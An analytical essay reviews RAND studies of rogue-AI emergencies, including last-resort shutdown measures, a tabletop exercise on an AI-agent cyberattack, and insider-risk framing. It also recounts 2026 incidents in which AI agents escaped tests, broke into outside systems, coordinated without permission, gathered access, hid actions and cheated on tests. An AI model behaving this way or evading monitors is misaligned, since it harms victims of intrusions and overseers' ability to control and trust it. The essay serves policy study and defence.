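Vermeer also considered shutting down the global internet, which might stop an AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch, and its networks are connected by more than 1,500 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, satellites and many private links. The United States might have the best chance of disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organizations that run its top level are headquartered there. But a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for people's convenience. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI running on the computers it had already reached, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

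The remaining option was to fight the rogue AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considered such tools more likely to work than the other options, but they were highly speculative. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to defeat it, and then people could lose control of the hunter too. The hunter's main advantage would be access to whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could.

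Vermeer suggested combining the options by trying AI tools first, shutting down the internet to limit the AI's spread, and using nuclear electromagnetic pulses only if everything else failed. But a tool that hunts the AI over the internet can't follow it after a shutdown, and the pulses might destroy the data centers the tool runs on.

Vermeer concluded that the available technical tools probably would not work reliably. He studied only three options in a worst case, so his conclusion doesn't rule out stopping a smaller incident. Governments that had planned together in advance could respond locally, for example by cutting power to a region's data centers, without taking the whole internet offline. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations were too slow once a crisis had begun, which supports Vermeer's advice to coordinate beforehand. *Infinite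 Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND also rehearsed the US response to a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Why a model would go wrong

Vermeer also concluded that, without an effective cure, it would be "imperative that we never encounter such a crisis". He listed several approaches to prevention, including alignment research, using AI to guard other AI, and stopping development, but said he had not tried to judge their relative value. He had rejected stopping development six months earlier, before he found that the emergency measures he studied were unlikely to work. That finding gives less reason to expect that people could fix a mistake afterward, though it doesn't prove that stopping is right.

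Prevention requires an explanation of how a model comes to have the wrong aims. Developers reward behavior that looks right instead of writing aims into the model directly, so a model that only appears to do the task can earn the same reward as one that does it. Stix and colleagues mention AI systems that cheated to get high scores on tests. To prevent this, a developer would have to decide whether to change the rewards, improve the tests or find a way to inspect what the model had learned. RAND's emergency planning offers little help with that choice. Somani and colleagues urged developers to make alignment a priority, but they listed this under containment and mitigation, alongside protecting model weights and improving safety culture.

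RAND had a reasonable case for this division of labor, since planning a response to loss of control can be useful without research into its causes, provided that someone else does that research. Gruetzemacher (2026), who had reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, observed that extensive work existed on alignment and prevention but very little on what to do once an AI was operating outside human control. His own framework therefore covers containing and neutralizing the AI, and building infrastructure and institutions that could withstand it.

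The Existential Risk Observatory praised RAND's extinction report for concentrating on AI's capabilities instead of alignment. It reasoned that a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous either because it was misaligned or because a malicious person controlled it. That is a good reason to measure capabilities, but it doesn't make alignment less important. Two equally capable models would pose very different dangers if one reliably accepted a shutdown and the other resisted it.

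Apollo Research's approach falls between RAND's emergency planning and work on alignment. Stix and colleagues judged that researchers understood too little about a model's abilities and tendencies to base a plan on them, so they advise officials to consider instead where an organization uses an AI, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. If a coding assistant can read a company's database but not change it, it can't erase the data through that connection, whether it is misaligned or simply malfunctioning. Security teams already limit employees' access in the same way to reduce insider risk.

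These limits could prevent many of the incidents that RAND's emergency plans would otherwise have to handle, but Stix and colleagues doubted the limits would last. They expected companies and governments to give AI more access because it would be profitable or strategically useful. A very advanced AI might also persuade people to grant it more permissions. They thought society would probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI had, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something went wrong.

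Better training could make that less likely, but Stix and colleagues warned that malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem, so governments need emergency plans. But an emergency response deals with one model at a time, and a replacement trained the same way may have the same fault.

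## The simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents

In a 2025 RAND exercise, four groups of officials and analysts were asked to advise the president after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. The players did not know at first who was responsible, but later learned that it was AI agents outside anyone's control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed, and that some responses ruled out others. Vermeer's study of last-resort measures starts after officials have identified a rogue AI, while the exercise covers the earlier stage, when they might still suspect a foreign government.

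### A two-hour meeting of the Principals Committee

The exercise belongs to a RAND series called "Day After AGI", but the method is older than modern AI. *The Day After... Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) applied it to the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND then adapted it to attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes that version, in which senior national security officials worked through an invented crisis with people from the telecommunications and information industries.

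Smith and colleagues thought the effects of AGI were too uncertain for the government to manage mainly through policies made in advance. They expected policy to develop through crises instead, so they saw value in practicing for some. By October 2025, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven, who described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so it is easy to repeat with different people. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The players hear a briefing, question the expert who gives it, discuss options prepared by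 their fictional staffs, and recommend a course of action. They repeat these steps as the scenario advances.

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
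| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The totals are the author's calculations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience, and two-thirds of all players were analysts. RAND invited officials from the defense, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. It looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or who had shown an interest in it, so the players probably knew more about the subject than a real committee would.

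Smith and colleagues often say how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether officials reasoned differently from analysts.

### The attack in two turns

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits computer-controlled machines and equipment, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but the government is struggling to identify the attackers. The players had to recommend a response despite this uncertainty and suggest how to prevent further attacks. Their options included taking military action against states that seemed to be involved and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents.

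The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through digital systems worldwide, and have begun to take control of factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals. The players look back at their earlier advice and discuss what to do next.

RAND set the story in the near future and told players to assume that technology and world politics had otherwise changed little. The players therefore had to work with roughly the defenses, alliances and rivalries of 2025.

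### How the suspected attacker changed the response

All four groups discussed who had most likely launched the attack and whether China was involved. The table shows the responses they favored for each suspect. The last column is the author's interpretation.

| Suspected attacker | What players favored | Role of China | Likely cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state (China) | Treating the attack as an act of war, and acting first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy | War with a country whose help the United States needs |
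| A terrorist group | Building a broad international coalition | Desired member | Time lost hunting for people who had nothing to do with it |
| An AI without a sponsor | Locking down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner | A hostile state gains time and learns about US defenses |

Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China around Taiwan while also working closely with China to contain an AI. They wanted Chinese cooperation against terrorists too, so the main conflict was between blaming China and blaming anyone else. In the first days of such a crisis, it might be more urgent to find out whether China was responsible than whether the attacker was human.

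RAND's five tiers of cyber operation would be little help in telling whether a state or an AI was behind the attack, because a capable state and a capable AI could belong in the same tier.

Knowing the most likely culprit also isn't enough to choose the best response. Suppose officials think there is a 70 percent chance that China launched the attack and a 30 percent chance that a rogue AI did. They rate the harm from the right response at 0, from wrongly asking China for help at 30, and from wrongly confronting China at 100, because it could start a war.

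- Confronting China has an expected harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30.
- Cooperating with China has an expected harm of 0.7 × 30 = 21.

Cooperation is the better choice in this example, even though China is probably guilty. Different estimates of harm could reverse that answer. Knowing for certain who was responsible would let officials avoid the expected harm of 21, so they should wait to find out as long as the delay does less harm than that (author's calculations).

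Waiting would be hard, though. Players in every group worried about further attacks, and the less they knew about what might come next, the more they favored aggressive or preventive action. This pushed them to act quickly, perhaps against the wrong country, even though doubt about who the attacker was is a reason for caution.

Players suggested starting with "no-regret" responses, meaning measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. "No-regret" is too strong a term for some of these, since isolating a data center could also cut off a hospital that relies on it. The players recognized that emergency measures could do serious social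 and economic damage, and they asked for estimates of it.

### An attacker with no known aims

Players learned in the second turn who the attacker was, but they still couldn't complete an ordinary threat assessment. The AI didn't communicate with them, so they asked for a better understanding of its motivations and "psychology". Some also wanted rules of engagement (rules on when and how armed forces may use force) for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

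All four groups wanted to attack the AI, but they didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, a co-author of the exercise report, examined such weapons the following month in his paper on last resorts. The players also asked for ways to deter aggression by China and other states that might take advantage of the crisis, not by the AI. Deterrence works by threatening something an opponent values, and nobody knew what the AI valued.

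Looking for a psychology may also be a mistake, because an AI that spreads across the world might still be carrying out a badly worded instruction. In that case, the developer's records might explain more than negotiating would. The agents might also have no common purpose, in which case stopping or persuading one copy would have little effect on the others.

### What the players found missing

Many players thought existing US capabilities would be insufficient against such an attack. They feared an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI were responsible and had spread as far as the scenario described. They named capabilities and plans that the government should have ready beforehand.

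| What players wanted | Why | Groups that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | To find the origin or owner of an AI agent, learn whether the attack was deliberate, and develop countermeasures | All four |
| Targeted shutdown of vehicles, robots and other connected machines | To stop infected or vulnerable machines without turning everything off | All four |
| Backups for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care | To restore services if the original systems were beyond repair | All four |
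| A way to counterattack a rogue AI | To reduce its reach or destroy it | All four |
| A back channel to China about rogue AI | To build familiarity with the threat before a crisis | All four |
| Plans for informing the public | To avoid panic and tell people how to help | Two |
| Secure communications | To coordinate a response if the AI controlled normal networks | One |

The first item would be hard for the government to build alone, because most AI experts work for private companies. Players suggested some form of rapid partnership with AI laboratories. Officials would also need the owners of affected networks to tell them what the AI was doing.

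A targeted shutdown presents similar problems. The government would need to know which machines were in use and work with the companies that make and operate them, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over a network. Two groups discussed security and civil rights concerns about such switches. For example, if the switches worked remotely, an attacker who gained control of them could stop a city's vehicles without infecting any of them.

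The last row of the table shows a flaw in the players' plans. Every group recommended measures in the second turn that depended on coordinating with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The other groups' plans might have failed at the first attempt to communicate. Exercises are good at exposing this kind of oversight, and officials can correct it whatever they think of the scenario.

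The two groups that discussed public messaging couldn't agree on what citizens should do. Some players thought the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that people might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Smith and colleagues reduced the players' requests to three priorities: fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. They suggested that these may deserve investment, but did not estimate their cost or show that they would work.

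Much of the list would also help against human attackers, as would the emergency measures that Somani and colleagues recommended. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a broader study of AI and cyberattacks, also recommended more government AI expertise and stronger infrastructure. Shamir and colleagues found that officials in the later European exercises, where criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT, wanted regular reviews of cyberdefenses and independent experts to assess AI risks. All three studies come from RAND, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Players had the fewest practical ideas for the requests that depend most on the attacker being an AI, such as ways to counterattack it or understand its aims.

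### Tracing an AI agent to its owner

A real case in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to attribute an attack even when the AI agent has an owner. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was involved. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion after escaping from a test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

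According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face could see what the agent did on its systems, while OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in its test. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The paper calls for a protocol that would let a victim send such a request and have the responsible AI company trace the agent quickly. This could work well for agents that run on a company's own service, but it would help much less against agents like those in RAND's second turn if they had copied themselves onto computers that no AI company controlled.

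The case also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three branches that RAND's players discussed. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that the models hacked real systems while trying to complete assigned security tests and had not gone "completely rogue". The models had an owner, but the owner had not ordered the attack. Some of RAND's players had anticipated this possibility when they asked for ways to find an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

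The law of attribution also assumes that people are in charge. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) divides attribution into three questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one doesn't answer the next. For an AI without a sponsor, investigators might find out where it was built and who first ran it, but nobody would have commanded the attack.

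Malik and colleagues also cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. It warns that tracing an operation to a government's computers is usually not enough to blame that government. The warning applies especially to an AI that spreads by itself, since it could attack from any computers it has taken over, including those of the Chinese army.

Malik and colleagues argue that when a military cyber command uses an autonomous system, the state is responsible for what the system does. If RAND's fictional agents had begun as a Chinese military program, China might be legally responsible for the 26 deaths even if nobody there had wanted them. The United States would still need China's help to stop the agents, and the players considered it very difficult to work with a state while holding it responsible.

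### What four scripted sessions can show

The exercise is evidence of how 50 people reasoned about a crisis that RAND had written. The designers left the attacker's identity out of the first turn, so it isn't surprising that every group discussed it. The players' preferred responses were very incompatible, which is more informative. But RAND had also written the options they discussed, and another set might have produced less conflict.

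In the second turn, the players received confirmation that AI agents were responsible, whereas real officials might get only a disputed intelligence assessment, and some might keep blaming China. The exercise therefore tested decisions before and after attribution, but not how officials would identify the attacker or convince other countries that the attribution was correct. The report also doesn't mention anyone playing China, so the players' hopes for Chinese cooperation went untested.

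RAND reports no votes, and its analysts identified the main issues from notes, which included points that players had only implied. They also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. Even without those changes, four groups would be a small sample. If only half of all such groups would ask for a certain capability, all four groups in a sample would ask for it about 6 percent of the time (author's calculation).

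The sessions provide no evidence of how likely a rogue AI is. Smith and colleagues emphasized loss of control because the harm could be very large, but acknowledged that it was unclear how it might happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) addresses likelihood more directly and finds only "weak plausibility" for most components of such an event. But it advises policymakers to treat this finding as a starting point for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk.

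Playing through a crisis can also make it seem more serious. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reported that players in RAND's earlier cyber exercise took the threat far more seriously as they learned about and debated it. They may have come to understand the threat better, or two hours of discussing a disaster may have made it feel more likely. The alarm of RAND's 2025 players is therefore weak evidence about the danger. Donors interested in AI risk, including Open Philanthropy, paid for part of the 2025 exercise, though RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.

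Smith and colleagues proposed running the scenario again with players who could quickly analyze and attribute the attack. Comparing those sessions with the first four would better test whether faster attribution improves decisions, not only whether players want it.

### When the rival is known

In another exercise in the series, players knew who the actor was. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a US company said it had already achieved AGI and asked the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up US development or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead in exchange for an understanding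 with China.

Players in both exercises had to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it. The choice in Robot Insurgency depended largely on a fact that investigators might be able to establish. Better intelligence about China's program might not have brought players to agree in Two Moonshots, where the choice depended on which danger they considered worse.

A later exercise about biological weapons, with 119 participants over ten sessions, combined the two kinds of problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors.

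## The misaligned model as an insider, and harms with no attacker

The AI agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise attacked the United States from outside, much as a foreign enemy would. Other researchers, most of them outside RAND, compare a misaligned model to an insider, someone who misuses access that an organization has granted. The comparison helps in deciding what a model may access and how closely to watch it. It helps much less with understanding a model's motives or deterring it, and it doesn't cover harms that nobody intends, such as accidents, races between companies or a slow loss of human influence.

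### A definition that doesn't require malice

Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network presented the idea of a misaligned model as an insider to the US government in a June 2026 memorandum. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) begins with the definition used by the government's National Insider Threat Task Force, which says an insider threat is the danger that someone will "use her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to US security. This definition covers both a spy who sells a secret file and an employee who leaves one on a train, and it could also cover a misaligned model.

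AI models increasingly have the access the definition requires. According to the memorandum, they run on the Department of War's classified networks, and the department's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues matched the ways models misbehave to categories security officials already use.

| Behavior | How the government might classify it |
|---|---|
| Secretly reporting information without telling the developer or the organization using the model | Leak |
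| Blackmailing developers or users | Leak |
| Tampering with a task or system | Sabotage or another cyber threat |
| Trying to copy itself elsewhere | Unauthorized disclosure, cyber threat or theft |
| Mishandling sensitive information by mistake | Accidental disclosure, or "spill" |

Some of these matches are loose. US guidance defines a leak as a deliberate disclosure to the media, so officials still have to consider intent before calling a model's action a leak. And a blackmailer who only threatens to reveal a secret hasn't disclosed it.

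Most US rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programs based on them may overlook AI models. Pistillo and colleagues warn that this gap could make models riskier than employees, whom agencies already watch. Ordinary cybersecurity rules give agencies some protection by limiting what software can do, but insider programs also look for signs of trouble in someone the organization already trusts.

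The memorandum goes too far when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Much of its evidence comes from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behavior, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave that way in ordinary use.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The next month, OpenAI models that had escaped from a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, providing evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents had communicated with one another without permission and broken into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The company called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

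OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected, so at first the models treated real companies as part of the exercise.

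Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a developer that ran a million similar tests would expect about 43 such runs (author's calculations). AI companies run so many tests that even behavior this rare can cause real break-ins.

Earlier incidents had received less attention. The Decoder reports that METR published a study in May 2026 of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents tried to hide what they had done.

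### Access and monitoring

Personnel security, the practice of protecting an organization from its own staff, has methods that might help. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders in detail. Paul Martin once headed the UK government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

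Their comparison is strongest for what happens after an organization has granted access. They list 11 measures for managing trusted employees, including access limits, monitoring and investigation. Ten have a counterpart for AI, and the exception is the procedure for people who leave (author's count). The dangers are similar too. Employees often keep old access rights when they change jobs, and a model can accumulate permissions it no longer needs.

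Monitoring can even work better on a model than on a person, because many models write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI found that its system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company had not been running it on those tests. However, Martin and Mercer caution that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision.

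Warning signs are useful only if they reach someone who understands them. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorized behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't recognize how serious it was. An organization can miss a human insider in the same way, when colleagues notice something odd and nobody puts their observations together.

### Motive

Investigators of human insiders look for debts, grievances and contacts with foreign governments. A model has none of these, and the 2026 incidents suggest that its assigned task may matter more than any lasting disposition. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observed that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods it does not have permission to use.

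OpenAI's findings support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the total (author's calculation) but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents kept looking for answers to problems that seemed impossible, and some took increasingly risky steps. To prevent this, a security officer would check whether a model had a safe way to give up.

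The assigned task doesn't explain all of the models' behavior. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the group. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but one of its models correctly identified the systems it had reached as a real company's and continued anyway.

### Vetting

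Martin and Mercer found that none of the usual checks on job applicants, such as identity, qualifications and criminal record, carry over directly to AI. But developers can test a model far more thoroughly than any employer could test a person, by placing it in thousands of invented situations. Martin and Mercer suggest that an evaluation might take only a day, given enough resources.

A model that passes in one setting may fail in another. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This supports Pistillo and colleagues' advice to test models in the setting where they will work. Developers also update models after approving them, and Martin and Mercer warn that the new version may get less scrutiny than the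 original.

Personnel security is also a weak field to borrow from. Martin and Mercer, who want AI experts to learn from it, admit that many of its practices are supported by only limited evidence.

### Deterrence and retraining

Martin and Mercer include deterrence among the defenses against AI insiders, but they would aim it at outsiders who might try to manipulate a model. If a model misbehaves without outside influence, there is no outsider to deter. The threat of prison deters people because they value their freedom, but threatening to shut down the model could backfire. A model with a reason to avoid shutdown would also have a reason to hide what it was doing.

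Unlike employers, developers can change the insider itself. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. It could also isolate the weights of the model mainly responsible because, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers while the agents reached other companies' systems. Although a human insider can flee the country, a developer can stop every copy of a model at once, provided that no copy is outside its control.

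But training can also create the problem. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced it. This makes the developer partly responsible for the insider's character, which is rarely true of an employer. Retraining that penalizes only the misbehavior developers notice may also produce a model that is better at avoiding detection.

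### Many copies of one insider

An agency might replace 1,000 employees with 1,000 copies of one model. Suppose each employee has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, and the model has the same chance of being misaligned in a way that affects every copy.

| | 1,000 employees | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad insiders | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
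| Chance of more than five | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are bad | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The average is the same, but the risks are very different (author's calculations). The agency with human staff should expect a disloyal employee now and then, while the one with AI staff will probably have no trouble, but if it does, it may have no trustworthy copies left to help.

This weakens one of the oldest defenses against insiders, which is to require two people for a dangerous action. If two people each have an independent 1 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are is 0.01 percent. With two copies of the same model, it could be as high as 1 percent. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different companies to check one another, which would help as long as the models don't have the same faults.

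Real copies do not behave identically. In the OpenAI incident, some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. Each agent had a different history of tasks and messages, which may explain the differences. The true risk therefore probably lies between the two columns. But agents can influence one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to act without authorization, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

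### Intruder, insider, accident or negligent operator

SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* treats the Hugging Face incident as insider risk, while Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames how the company managed its agents.

| Category | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | The agents entered systems whose owners had not let them in | No person directed the break-ins |
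| Insider | The agents began with legitimate access to a test environment | They had no legitimate access to the outside companies |
| Accident | Neither developer intended the break-ins | Some agents recognized that their actions might be unauthorized |
| Negligent operator | The developers tested capable models with weaker safeguards and too little monitoring | No court has found either company negligent |

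The best category depends partly on whose systems officials are considering. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were intruders, and it needed the same defenses against them as against any other hacker. To OpenAI, they were closer to insiders, because they misused a position the company had given them.

Anthropic's incidents look more like accidents. The company judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This reasonably describes how they began, since the models had false information about where they were. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that judgment, and that judgment doesn't fully explain why one model continued after recognizing that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognized the same thing. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

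Hacking laws were written with human intruders in mind. Alston & Bird note that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The case is harder when an AI agent does it, because prosecutors would have to show what some person knew. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the company behind the agent could be liable. In Britain, where the computer misuse law dates from 1990, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offense.

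"Negligent operator" is probably the most useful category for a government, even before a court decides what counts as negligence, because it identifies someone who can test the isolation, turn on the monitoring and pay for the damage. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, think the case was probably too minor to trigger the reporting duties in the California, Illinois and New York laws on frontier AI. They propose a reporting standard for models that companies use internally, covering the models' "means, motives, and opportunities" to cause harm. But blaming the operator doesn't explain why a model misbehaved. Two equally careless companies could get very different results if one company's model stops when it reaches a real system and the other's continues.

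### Warning levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the think tank Institute for Security and Technology adapts intelligence agencies' method of indications and warning to the problem, without choosing a category for it. The paper lists seven types of behavior to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal not intended in training, and a gradual loss of alignment. It defines warning levels by where and how often such behavior appears.

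| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviors |
| 1 | Some of them, but only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behavior |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviors in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
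| 5 | Controls that no longer work, and large-scale harm that is difficult to contain |

These levels could provide early warning because, unlike Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control, they can rise before anyone suffers serious harm.

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that "hard evidence" of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. Six months later, its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated that summer's incidents at Level 2. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, it considered one from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, in which an agent used fake online identities to try to pressure the person in charge of a software project into accepting malicious code, but that person refused.

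The rating is open to question. RAND identified three of its seven behaviors in the British case, and its table lists three behaviors in a single case under Level 4. It also found agents from two companies acquiring resources without permission, which could count as the consistent pattern described under Level 3. It is unclear whether an incident must meet all the conditions for a level or only one, and an official who had promised to act at Level 4 would need to know which.

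The levels also have a larger gap. The institute expects loss of control to develop gradually, as models gain influence over society, the economy and decisions, but the levels depend only on seven behaviors of the models themselves. If companies and governments handed over decisions to models that never deceived or disobeyed anyone, the level would stay at 0.

### Accidents and races

Some harms are hard to trace to any single model or person. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents are essentially inevitable in complex technological systems, even with flawless management. Anthropic's incidents partly fit this description. The company misunderstood its testing partner, gave its models false information and did not monitor the tests in real time. Each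 of these failures might have been harmless without the others, and removing a bad insider wouldn't have fixed them.

A race between developers can cause harm even if every company understands the danger. Suppose two companies each choose between testing a model for three more months and releasing it now. If both test, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 2. If only one tests, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4. Each company does better by releasing now whatever the other does, since it gains 4 instead of 3 if its rival tests and 2 instead of 1 if its rival releases. Both therefore release and gain 2, although each would have gained 3 if both had tested.

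The example leaves out the cost of an accident. A company that expected to bear that cost itself would have more reason to test. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It described the cost and the delay to its research as significant. A company can therefore slow down on its own, but OpenAI did so after its models had broken into another company, and its decision didn't bind its competitors.

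### Losing influence without losing control of any one model

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without an accident or a hostile AI. People have this influence partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of that work, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, depends less on taxing wages and may listen less to its citizens.

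Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI. Each step may look sensible. A company uses AI because it is cheaper, its competitors follow, and officials use AI to keep up with the companies they regulate. Every model may do exactly what its owner asked, so aligning models better with their owners' wishes wouldn't necessarily help.

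The argument is hard to test, partly because it describes a long process with many causes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This is a serious weakness if the same process damages the institutions AI development depends on, such as stable governments and financial markets, because progress might then slow. But a slowdown wouldn't remove the danger, since people could lose a great deal of influence before it happened.

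The analyst's usual questions are of little use here, because no threat actor carries out the process and there is no attack chain to interrupt. Measuring uplift would be misleading, because each organization that adopts AI may become more productive. Officials could still look for signs of trouble, such as a falling share of important decisions that people can understand and reverse, but they would be measuring the condition of society, as economists do, rather than an enemy's abilities.

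### Whether agencies need someone to blame

A security official might reply that agencies can act only on threats they can assign to someone. Police need a suspect, diplomats need a government to negotiate with, and regulators need a company bound by their rules. None of them can act on a warning that humanity may slowly lose influence. On this view, RAND was right to focus on attackers and leave broader social changes to others.

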